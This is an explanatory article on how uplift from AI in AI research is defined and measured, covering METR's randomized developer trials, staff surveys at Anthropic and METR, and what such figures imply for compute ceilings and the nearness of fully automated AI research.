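# How much AI speeds up AI research, and what that shows about how near automated AI research is

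## What is AI uplift, and why might it show how near automated AI research is?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the engineering and research that produce better AI models. The people who do this work now use AI for much of it, and since 2024 companies, outside evaluators and academics have tried to measure how much it helps. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. Uplift matters because AI that could do all of AI R&D might go on improving itself with little human involvement, and growing uplift looks like a sign that such AI is getting closer.

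The results vary widely. Kwa (2026) recalls a study from early 2025 in which AI slowed programmers by about 20%. In November 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and has produced many of the measurements of uplift. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

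The two figures measure different things, though both are called "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the term's uses: any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI, the help AI might give to people planning harm, and the improvement of one model version over another. Readers therefore need to know what was measured before they can interpret an uplift figure.

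### What AI researchers do all week

Ines, an invented researcher, works at a company that trains large models. She chooses which of several ideas for improving the next model to test. She writes the code, assembles the data and puts the job in a queue for chips. When it finishes, she works out whether the improvement is real or due to chance, and uses the answer to decide what to try next. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI R&D into similar steps: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results.

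Chips are scarce. AI companies often put a large part of their computing power into experiments, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and a chip running Ines's test cannot run a colleague's. Researchers therefore spend some of their time waiting for chips, and writing code faster would not shorten that wait.

AI has taken on some parts of this working week sooner than others, starting with coding. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that some staff hand over all of their coding. AI also helps to keep experiments running. In a case from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the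 machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

Choosing what to work on has changed least. Anthropic describes how its employees' tasks grow as they gain experience. A newcomer might fix a broken export button, someone more experienced might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. By mid-2026 Claude could work out its own method for solving a vague problem like the slow network, but Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals.

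According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan, Winter and their co-authors, the proportion of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In August, people were still more closely involved in about three-quarters of the work.

### From one task to the whole of research

Suppose Ines works 40 hours a week. Before AI she spent 20 of them on code and 20 on everything else. AI now makes her four times as fast at code and no faster at the rest.

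Her *task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. For a piece of code it is 4, so a script that would take eight hours to write takes two. For a decision about what to try next it is 1, meaning AI doesn't speed it up.

Her week does not become four times as productive. If she did exactly the work she used to do, the code would take 5 hours and the rest 20, so she would finish in 25 hours instead of 40, a gain of 1.6 times. In practice she will fill the free time, and since code has become cheap she will write more of it. Say she goes on dividing her week evenly:

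| | Hours per week | Output before AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Everything else | 20 | 20 | 20 |

(One unit of output is what she could do in an hour before AI.) Without AI, this new week's work would have taken her 100 hours, so the gain measured on her new tasks is 2.5 times, although the same tool gave a gain of 1.6 times on her old tasks.

Her employer wants to know her *value uplift*, which is how many times more valuable her whole output is with AI. Neither number quite measures this. In a note on how people switch tasks when AI makes some of them faster, METR (2026) showed that value uplift lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones under some simplifying assumptions, mainly that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. If they misjudge how much it helps, value uplift may not lie between the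 two gains.

Calculating an exact figure requires a rule for how code and other work combine. METR's illustration takes the square root of the two outputs multiplied together, which is higher, for a given total, when the outputs are balanced. For Ines, this gives √(20 × 20) = 20 before AI and √(80 × 20) = 40 with it. Ines produces four times as much code but has no more ideas to test, so the total value only doubles, a value uplift of 2.

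The gap can be much wider. Suppose Ines has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data in half an hour, when building it herself would have taken ten hours. The task speedup is 20, but she would never have spent ten hours on a dashboard, and having one may barely improve her project. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 found a gap in the same direction. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked about it. In a separate analysis of transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they did with an AI coding tool, but the analyst thought the true effect on productivity was substantially lower.

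*Researcher uplift* extends the measurement from one person to the whole research staff. It is the factor X such that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything X times faster. Ines has a colleague, Tomas, who spends most of his 40 hours planning experiments and only 8 on code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a general form of the square-root rule in which uplift equals M raised to the power β, where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time spent on code before AI. For Ines this is 4 to the power 0.5, again 2, and for Tomas it is 4 to the power 0.2, or about 1.3. If the two were equally productive before AI and their outputs simply add up, their researcher uplift is about 1.7. A headline about this tool could therefore truthfully report that it makes coding four times faster, that it gives Ines a value uplift of 2, or that it gives her small laboratory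 a researcher uplift of about 1.7.

*Progress acceleration* is the present rate at which AI models improve divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Models may improve faster because researchers work faster, but also because a company bought more chips or hired more people. Researcher uplift also speeds up progress by less than it speeds up researchers, because Ines's experiments still have to wait for computing power. Kwa guesses that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall speed of AI R&D. Researchers could also speed up without any acceleration in progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to maintain the current pace.

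Forecasters seem to distinguish between AI's ability and the pace of progress in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the probability that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, they put the probability at 18%.

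*Full automation of AI research* means that AI can do all the work of developing better AI without human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define a similar term, "R&D automatability", as the point at which AI can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. Both terms describe what AI can do, so companies might still employ human researchers past that point because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

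Full automation is also distinct from runaway progress. Fully automated research could still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. And progress could speed up a great deal while humans still do part of the work. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticized the company for missing this possibility.

### Why a compute ceiling depends on the distance

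A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. A compute ceiling is an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any one model. It is attractive for an international agreement because it turns a vague aim, such as stopping short of dangerous AI, into a number that inspectors could in principle check. Checking would not be easy. Anthropic, which says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

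A ceiling on training compute meant to prevent automated AI research has to be below the amount needed to train a model that could do that research, and nobody knows that amount. If it is ten times what today's largest model took, a ceiling at three times today's level would leave room for better models and some margin for error. If it is only twice today's level, the same ceiling would permit what it was supposed to prevent. If today's largest models are already almost able to do this research, a ceiling that works may have to be below the compute companies have already used to train a model. But a ceiling set far too low would make the world give up useful models that posed no such danger.

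The margin also shrinks with time, because better algorithms, data and methods raise software efficiency, the capability gained per unit of training compute. By one measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. If the same rate held for the largest models, which is far from certain, even the comfortable margin in the example (a ceiling at three, danger at ten) would disappear in about fifteen months. So whoever sets the ceiling needs to estimate how far today's models are from automating AI research and how fast that distance is shrinking.

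### The argument from uplift to nearness

Nobody can measure that distance directly, and uplift is a tempting substitute. Anthropic's own essay reasons in a similar way: the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, this is speeding up its work, and the trend, taken far enough and with enough compute, leads to a system that can develop its own successor. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

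1. AI speeds up researchers by a measured amount.
2. That amount tracks the share of research that AI can do.
3. So a rising amount shows that full automation is approaching.

Some arithmetic supports the claim that the speedup tracks the share of work AI helps with. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI did half of Ines's old work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so she could finish at most twice as fast. Conversely, someone who gets through a fixed list of tasks X times as fast must be getting help from AI on tasks that used to fill at least 1 − 1/X of the time. That is half the time for a twofold speedup and nine-tenths for a tenfold one.

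The result depends on which uplift goes into the formula. Ines's uplift on her old tasks was 1.6, which implies that AI helps with at least 37.5% of her former hours. That is correct, since the true figure is 50%. Her uplift of 2.5 on new tasks would imply at least 60%, which is too high. Helping Ines during an hour of work also doesn't mean that AI could replace her for that hour, so the speedup alone doesn't show what share of her work AI could do without her.

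Randomized trials, researchers' own reports and counts of AI-written code are evidence about step 1, the size of the speedup. The useful evidence about step 2 is what AI can do alone, as measured by contests between human experts and AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves), tests of whether AI can choose experiments and interpret them, and the length of the tasks it can complete.

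Step 3 is about a trend, so it needs measurements repeated over time. Growth in task length is one, and Chan, Winter and their co-authors cite tentative extrapolations in which AI would be able to carry out months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. The pace of AI progress is another, and is relevant to whether faster research is producing better models sooner. However, a faster pace is evidence of approaching automation only to the extent that AI is causing it.

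## What have randomized trials found about developers' speed with AI?

In a randomized trial, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. Without randomization, comparing work done with and without AI would also pick up other differences between the people or their tasks. Keen programmers may adopt new tools early, and anyone may save AI for the tasks that suit it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but they can still skew the results by chance, especially in small trials, and some of the most important trials here are small.

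### Early trials inside companies

The first large trials tested early versions of GitHub Copilot, which were primitive by today's standards and suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed. Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company gave randomly chosen developers access to the tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled the results for nearly 5,000 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They counted pull requests, which are finished changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the shared code. Developers with Copilot completed about 26% more of them.

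Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and let a randomly chosen group use the company's AI features. Those with AI finished about 21% faster.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out weaknesses in both kinds of trial. A count of pull requests can rise without more work getting done, because a developer with AI may split one change into three. Google's trial avoids this problem because it timed everyone on the same task. But an artificial task is usually self-contained and requires little knowledge of existing code, which makes it easier for AI than most real work. In an extreme case, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a very basic web server, and those with AI were 56% faster. The models' training data probably included many such servers.

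### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to study experienced developers doing real tasks, and to measure an outcome that AI could not inflate. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old with more than 1.1 million lines of code.

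Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other work that the project needed, splitting anything that would take more than two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed before the draw, AI could not change what counted as a task.

When the flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. When the flip didn't allow AI, they worked without any generative AI. In both cases, they usually recorded their screens, sent the finished code through the project's normal review, made the changes reviewers asked for and reported how long it had all taken.

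The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The quantity of interest was the change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means AI saved time. Dividing the two averages gives +34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a regression to the logarithm of completion time, using the forecasts as a measure of difficulty. They estimated that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) of +2% to +39%.

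Almost nobody had expected this result. Becker and colleagues had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict it, and offered them money for accuracy.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
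| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

(A task speedup below 1 is a slowdown.)

The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is only moderate, and a skeptic could reasonably doubt it, because the confidence interval starts at +2% and so barely excludes no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter threshold for new causal claims, a probability below 0.005 of seeing so large an effect by chance. A rough calculation from the interval gives a probability of about 0.03 for the slowdown. The evidence against the speedup that the developers expected is far stronger. Their forecast of −24% lies more than five standard errors from the result on the regression's logarithmic scale, so it's very hard to believe that AI sped them up by as much as they thought.

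### The gap between feeling faster and being faster

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, and weeks of first-hand experience barely changed their minds. The table's figures, taken at face value, imply that they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84).

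The 1.5 figure shouldn't be used as a standard correction for what people report, because it comes from 16 people who used one generation of tools. But the gap shows that even an expert who has just done the work can sincerely report a speedup when AI slowed them down. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey still thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when this trial was under way.

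Developers may have thought AI made them faster partly because it made the work feel easier. Some said that working with AI was less tiring, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. Becker and colleagues leave this possibility open because the developers' comments on it were mixed.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but reporting that a task took 90 minutes is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under different conditions. The researchers could check the reports against screen recordings, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown.

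### Why AI slowed them down

The slowdown is puzzling because developers were allowed to use AI but didn't have to, so anyone who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. Over-optimism is a plausible part of the explanation, because people who believe a tool is saving them time keep using it.

To see where developers' time went, the researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analyzed the 74 recordings that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle slightly more. Waiting took up only 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%.

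Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the over-optimism. Two of the five concern the developers and their projects. The developers knew their code well, so they had little to gain from help, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. Much of what they knew was also undocumented, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change.

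The remaining two explanations are limits of the models in early 2025. The models handled very large codebases badly and sometimes edited files unrelated to the task. Their output was also often not good enough to keep. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand. The trial was too small to test each cause separately, so these explanations are much less certain than the overall result.

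One participant's experience shows how the delays added up. He was the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He completed 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed. A performance problem he had expected to solve in half an hour took more than four hours with AI, as did a batch of tests he had estimated at one hour. The models' code did not match the style of neighboring files, and when he asked them to implement a web standard, they tended to reproduce memorized parts of older versions instead of following the text. One model kept adding a constant that is not in the standard.

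He found the repetitive work more fun with AI, because getting the agent to finish it without help became a kind of game. After rereading his notes, he was not surprised that the work had been slower with AI. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from single tasks, since his time estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with and without AI. One bug he fixed by hand took 6 minutes instead of the expected 20.

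### Objections to the 2025 result

The trial gives little support to the many critics who blamed the slowdown on inexperience. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they showed a similar slowdown to the rest, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The browser maintainer, who had little experience with coding agents himself, also doubted that inexperience mattered much. However, one developer, who seems to have been among the most experienced with agents, reportedly worked 38% faster with AI, as he had predicted. With about 15 tasks per person, his result may be luck, or it may be an early sign of a skill that takes longer than 50 hours to learn, which the trial could not have detected.

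The experiment may also have led developers to overuse AI, as several said it had. But those who described their use of AI as normal slowed down about as much as those who were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible. Developers also didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they could have, which would tend to shrink any measured speedup or slowdown.

The slowdown does not seem to be explained by developers doing extra work with AI, such as adding tests or features they would otherwise have left out. They did write more code with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. But developers who noticed their tasks growing slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down most if extra work were the cause. This comparison relies on the developers' own impressions of how their tasks grew, which is a weakness because the study found their impressions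 of AI unreliable.

Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so the researchers could not rule out that developers did the tasks without AI when they were fresh, although none reported doing so. The tasks were also smaller than the developers' usual work and left out code review and design discussions.

The most important limitation is the setting. Becker and colleagues explicitly do not claim that AI slowed down most developers in 2025, and they thought it might well help with new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to change the result even for these developers. In preliminary tests on tasks from several of the same projects, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote the core of a solution without human help but failed to meet the projects' requirements for documentation, formatting and tests. A model that also met those requirements would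 save a lot of time.

### The repeat, and the developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading quickly. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects that included smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI.

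In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and announced that they no longer trusted the method. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a task speedup of about 1.2, and the new developers took 4% less time. The intervals, −38% to +9% for the returning developers and −15% to +9% for the new ones, both include zero.

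For the returning developers, the estimate changed from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size. This may reflect better tools, since the developers and projects were of the same kind as before. But the second estimate covers only the ten of the original 16 developers who agreed to come back. The small gain among the new developers is harder to reconcile with the explanations from the first trial. If AI struggles most with huge, mature projects, then a group that included smaller and newer ones should have gained more than the returning developers. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, or the new group may have lost more of its keenest AI users before the trial began.

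METR worried most about the developers and tasks missing from its data. To see how these gaps distort the result, suppose Ines, the researcher from the earlier example, has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each. All ten would take her 40 hours without AI and 28 with it, so AI saves 30% of her time.

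Now Ines joins the trial. She knows that a coin flip may force her to do any submitted task without AI, so she holds back two of the four tasks on which AI helps most. The eight tasks she submits would take 32 hours without AI and 26 with it, so the trial finds a saving of 19%. If she holds back all four, it finds no saving. The randomization works correctly in both cases, but the submitted tasks no longer represent her work.

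Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Other developers never joined the trial. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Developers who expect to gain the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, and the trial has no data on those who did. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to join and made the results harder to compare with the first trial's. However, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason people stayed away.

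Some developers also abandoned tasks that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of his. If they mainly abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made it unclear what counts as time spent on a task. Suppose Ines sets an agent to work on one task and spends the next 40 minutes on another. AI looks slow if she counts those 40 minutes towards the first task, but very fast if she counts only the few minutes she spent giving instructions and checking the result. Errors of this kind could push the estimate in either direction. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed when they used AI, or that they now chose different kinds of task because agents were good at them, so even accurate times would not have captured the whole effect.

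METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that developers were likely benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considered the data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

This conclusion assumes that developers could predict where AI would help most, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, but in early 2025 their expectations were wrong on average. If they were still wrong, AI might not have helped much more on the missing tasks than on the others. There is some evidence that their expectations had become informative, at least for ranking tasks. In the data that METR released from the second trial, AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks for which developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and about 5% on the rest. The difference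 depends partly on the cutoff chosen, but it is in the direction that METR's argument needs.

We can only guess how far the true saving lies above the measured one. Across the whole released dataset, the measured saving is about 6%. If half of the relevant work is missing, and that half resembles the tasks and developers with the largest measured gains, the saving rises to about 20%. This estimate is deliberately high for the range the trial observed, but it could still be too low, because nobody measured the people who refused to take part, and they may gain more than anyone who did. METR notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias for developers in general. The trial offers very little evidence about the heaviest users of AI, who matter most to the question of automated research.

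### Other ways to run a trial

METR listed several alternatives, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay might persuade reluctant people to work without AI. But a short experiment would cover less of their normal work, and the pay needed to get them to work a day without AI presumably rises as AI gets better.

Researchers could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but the chance of being assigned to the group without AI would deter even more people from joining. The comparison would also be noisier, because developers differ widely in speed, and only a trial that randomizes tasks can compare each developer's speed with and without AI.

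A trial could also give every developer the same fixed task, as Google's did. This prevents developers from choosing favorable tasks, but it brings back the artificiality that METR had set out to avoid. The rest of METR's list covers methods other than trials: records of how developers use AI, better questionnaires, and tests of what agents can do alone.

Other researchers have had the same difficulty as METR. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who had run trials of AI in fields from biosecurity to education described their problems. Models changed quickly, participants differed in how well they could use AI, and what counted as normal working practice kept shifting. A control group that works without AI represents ordinary work well only if people ordinarily work without AI, and by 2026 many programmers no longer did.

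### Comparing two models on a fixed task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, tried to get around the refusals by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning the model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All participants had the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. Speeding up such a script is ordinary work for an engineer at an AI company.

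Each participant had eight hours of active human time. This limit suits work with agents because it counts the hours a person puts in, not how long the agent runs. METR measured how fast the script became. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after the full eight, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

The 1.8 figure compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6. The pilot did not test anyone without AI, so it did not measure the total speedup from AI, which is probably larger than 1.8 for this task. For example, if people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast on it as people with no AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people with no AI. The 1.8 also can't be compared directly with the 0.84 of 2025, because the two figures measure different things.

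The number also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Speeding up a slow program often gets harder after the early improvements, so the gap between the models might be wider or narrower at a different target. The task suits AI well because its goal is clear and anyone can run the script after each change to see whether it has become faster. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full studies, and the result is best read as a first test of the method.

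Even so, researchers can repeat this design with each new model, and participants have little reason to refuse because nobody has to give up AI. Repeated comparisons could show whether people are getting faster with each generation of models, even if the total gain over working without AI remained unknown. But some participants would still have to use an older model, and people may become reluctant to do that too.

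### From developers to a leading AI company

These trials are most relevant to one part of AI research, writing software. A company that trains large models has a huge codebase, experienced staff and a lot of unwritten knowledge, so the conditions that made AI less helpful in the 2025 trial exist there too. But its staff may have models that the public does not, and colleagues who have already worked out how to use them. The trial's participants mostly used a public model, in an editor that was new to more than half of them.

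The models have also changed since. The only trial with a statistically clear result for experienced developers on their own projects tested models from the first half of 2025, so it cannot show that AI slows anyone down in late 2026. It remains useful mainly because it revealed a gap between developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed.

A trial of coding tasks also doesn't measure *researcher uplift*. METR's two developer trials recorded how long people took to do tasks they had already chosen and defined. Results of this kind could overstate the gain for someone like Ines, who also has to choose experiments and interpret them. They could also understate it, because a task list fixed in advance leaves out worthwhile projects that people would only take on with AI.

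Even a trial inside the company, with its own staff and models, could mislead because projects compete for the same chips, a problem that open-source work mostly avoids. Suppose Ines's employer gives AI to a random half of its research projects and measures how many days each project takes to produce a result. The projects with AI have their code ready sooner and get to the chips first, so the others wait longer. The trial would show a large advantage for AI, even though the chips were always in use and the company might have run no more experiments than before. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this kind of interference among the main threats to trials of AI. Randomizing whole laboratories that do not share chips could avoid it, but there are too few of them, and competing companies are unlikely to give up AI for an experiment.

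A company could fairly easily randomize between models, as METR's pilot did, on tasks taken from its own research. This would measure how quickly its tools are improving better than asking staff how much faster they feel. Outsiders would still depend on the company to publish the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative.

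## How much faster do AI researchers say they work?

Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them don't require anyone to work without it, the requirement that undermined METR's second trial. They are also cheap, and companies can easily run them on their own research staff. But respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

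### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran one of the more detailed surveys between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI agents to program for only 7 months.

Respondents answered one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For the value questions, they first estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second estimate was how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI. The medians for the three value questions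 ranged from 1.4 to 2, compared with 3 for speed.

Respondents' answers to the three value questions were not very consistent with each other. Someone who would have produced half the value without AI should also need two months without it to match last month's work, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because a team loses time to coordination, but found no clear sign of this. Only about a third of respondents showed none of METR's warning signs for bad data. The most common sign was shares of working time that could not add up. METR removed the ten worst cases. Most of its main results do not depend on how strict this filter is, but the median for speed can change with it.

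The sample is also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have stronger views about AI than those who didn't. Many other respondents came through METR staff's professional networks.

METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. This may be because they know from the 2025 trial that people overestimate how much AI helps, and correct for it. METR weakly favors this explanation, but its staff might also overcorrect, have different tasks, or be less free to switch to work that suits AI. METR employees were also far more likely than strangers to respond to the survey, so their respondents probably include more people with nothing remarkable to report. If that explains part of the difference, the survey's medians are too high for technical workers in general.

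METR doubted most of the largest claims. Seven people gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions did not match what it knew of agents' abilities, and another two gave too little detail to judge. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this person's output had grown more in quantity than in value.

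### Why people report more speed than value

"Cadillac tasks", such as Ines's dashboard, probably explain much of the gap, and even a few hours of them can make it large. Suppose she spends 36 hours of her 40-hour week on her usual work, where AI doesn't help her at all. In the other 4 hours, she has AI build a small website for her results, which would have taken her 30 times as long by hand.

| | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI |
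|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 36 | 36 |
| Website | 4 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 156 |

Ines can truthfully say that this week's work would have taken her 156 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.9. But without AI she would have skipped the website and spent those 4 hours on her usual work. If the website is worth as much to her employer as 6 hours of that work, her week is worth 42 hours instead of 40, and her value uplift is 1.05. METR used a similar calculation to explain why it had expected an even wider gap between speed and value than the one it found.

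Anthropic's essay describes a real case of this kind. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That would be an enormous speedup, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without Claude, so presumably the company never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes were still worth something, but less than four years of salary.

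Such work was already common in 2025. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, and according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they used Claude in 60% of their work. Of the work Claude helped with, 27% would not otherwise have been done. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly a sixth of their work was extra.

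METR expects speed to overstate value more often than not, though not always. Extra work can be worth more than the usual work if, for example, AI lets a researcher test a promising idea that would have taken too long to implement.

### Anthropic's polls

In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of 50%, two to three times the gain of a year earlier. Their reported productivity therefore rose by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would have been without AI.

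Anthropic next surveyed smaller groups and published the results in the system cards for its new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the median heavy user reported a 2x gain, while the mean was above 3x because a few people gave much higher figures. METR notes that this survey and the one for Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

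The last part of that question should exclude projects people took on only because of AI, but it does so imperfectly. Ines's website, for example, could easily be part of a project she would have worked on regardless. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now, including those AI has made quick. Anthropic's figure of 4 would then be more comparable to the speed gain of 3 in METR's own survey than to the value gains of 1.4 to 2. The remaining difference between 4 and 3 could easily come from Anthropic's staff having a better model and more practice with it.

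Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x. It cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains, and adds that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. But it considers the overall claim plausible, and concludes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

Any forecast depends heavily on what counts as "output". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would "radically shorten" his timelines, meaning his estimate of how long it will take to reach very capable AI, if productivity means something like researcher uplift. He would not do so just because employees produced four times as much code or finished many small tasks they used to skip. The essay argues that credible measurements from inside the companies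 would also sway people who are more skeptical about fast progress, and that these are hard but feasible to obtain.

### Where the figure of 12 comes from

By October 2026 the reported speedup had reached about 12 times, in METR's assessment of Anthropic that month. The figure is the average answer from informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated it as very loose evidence.

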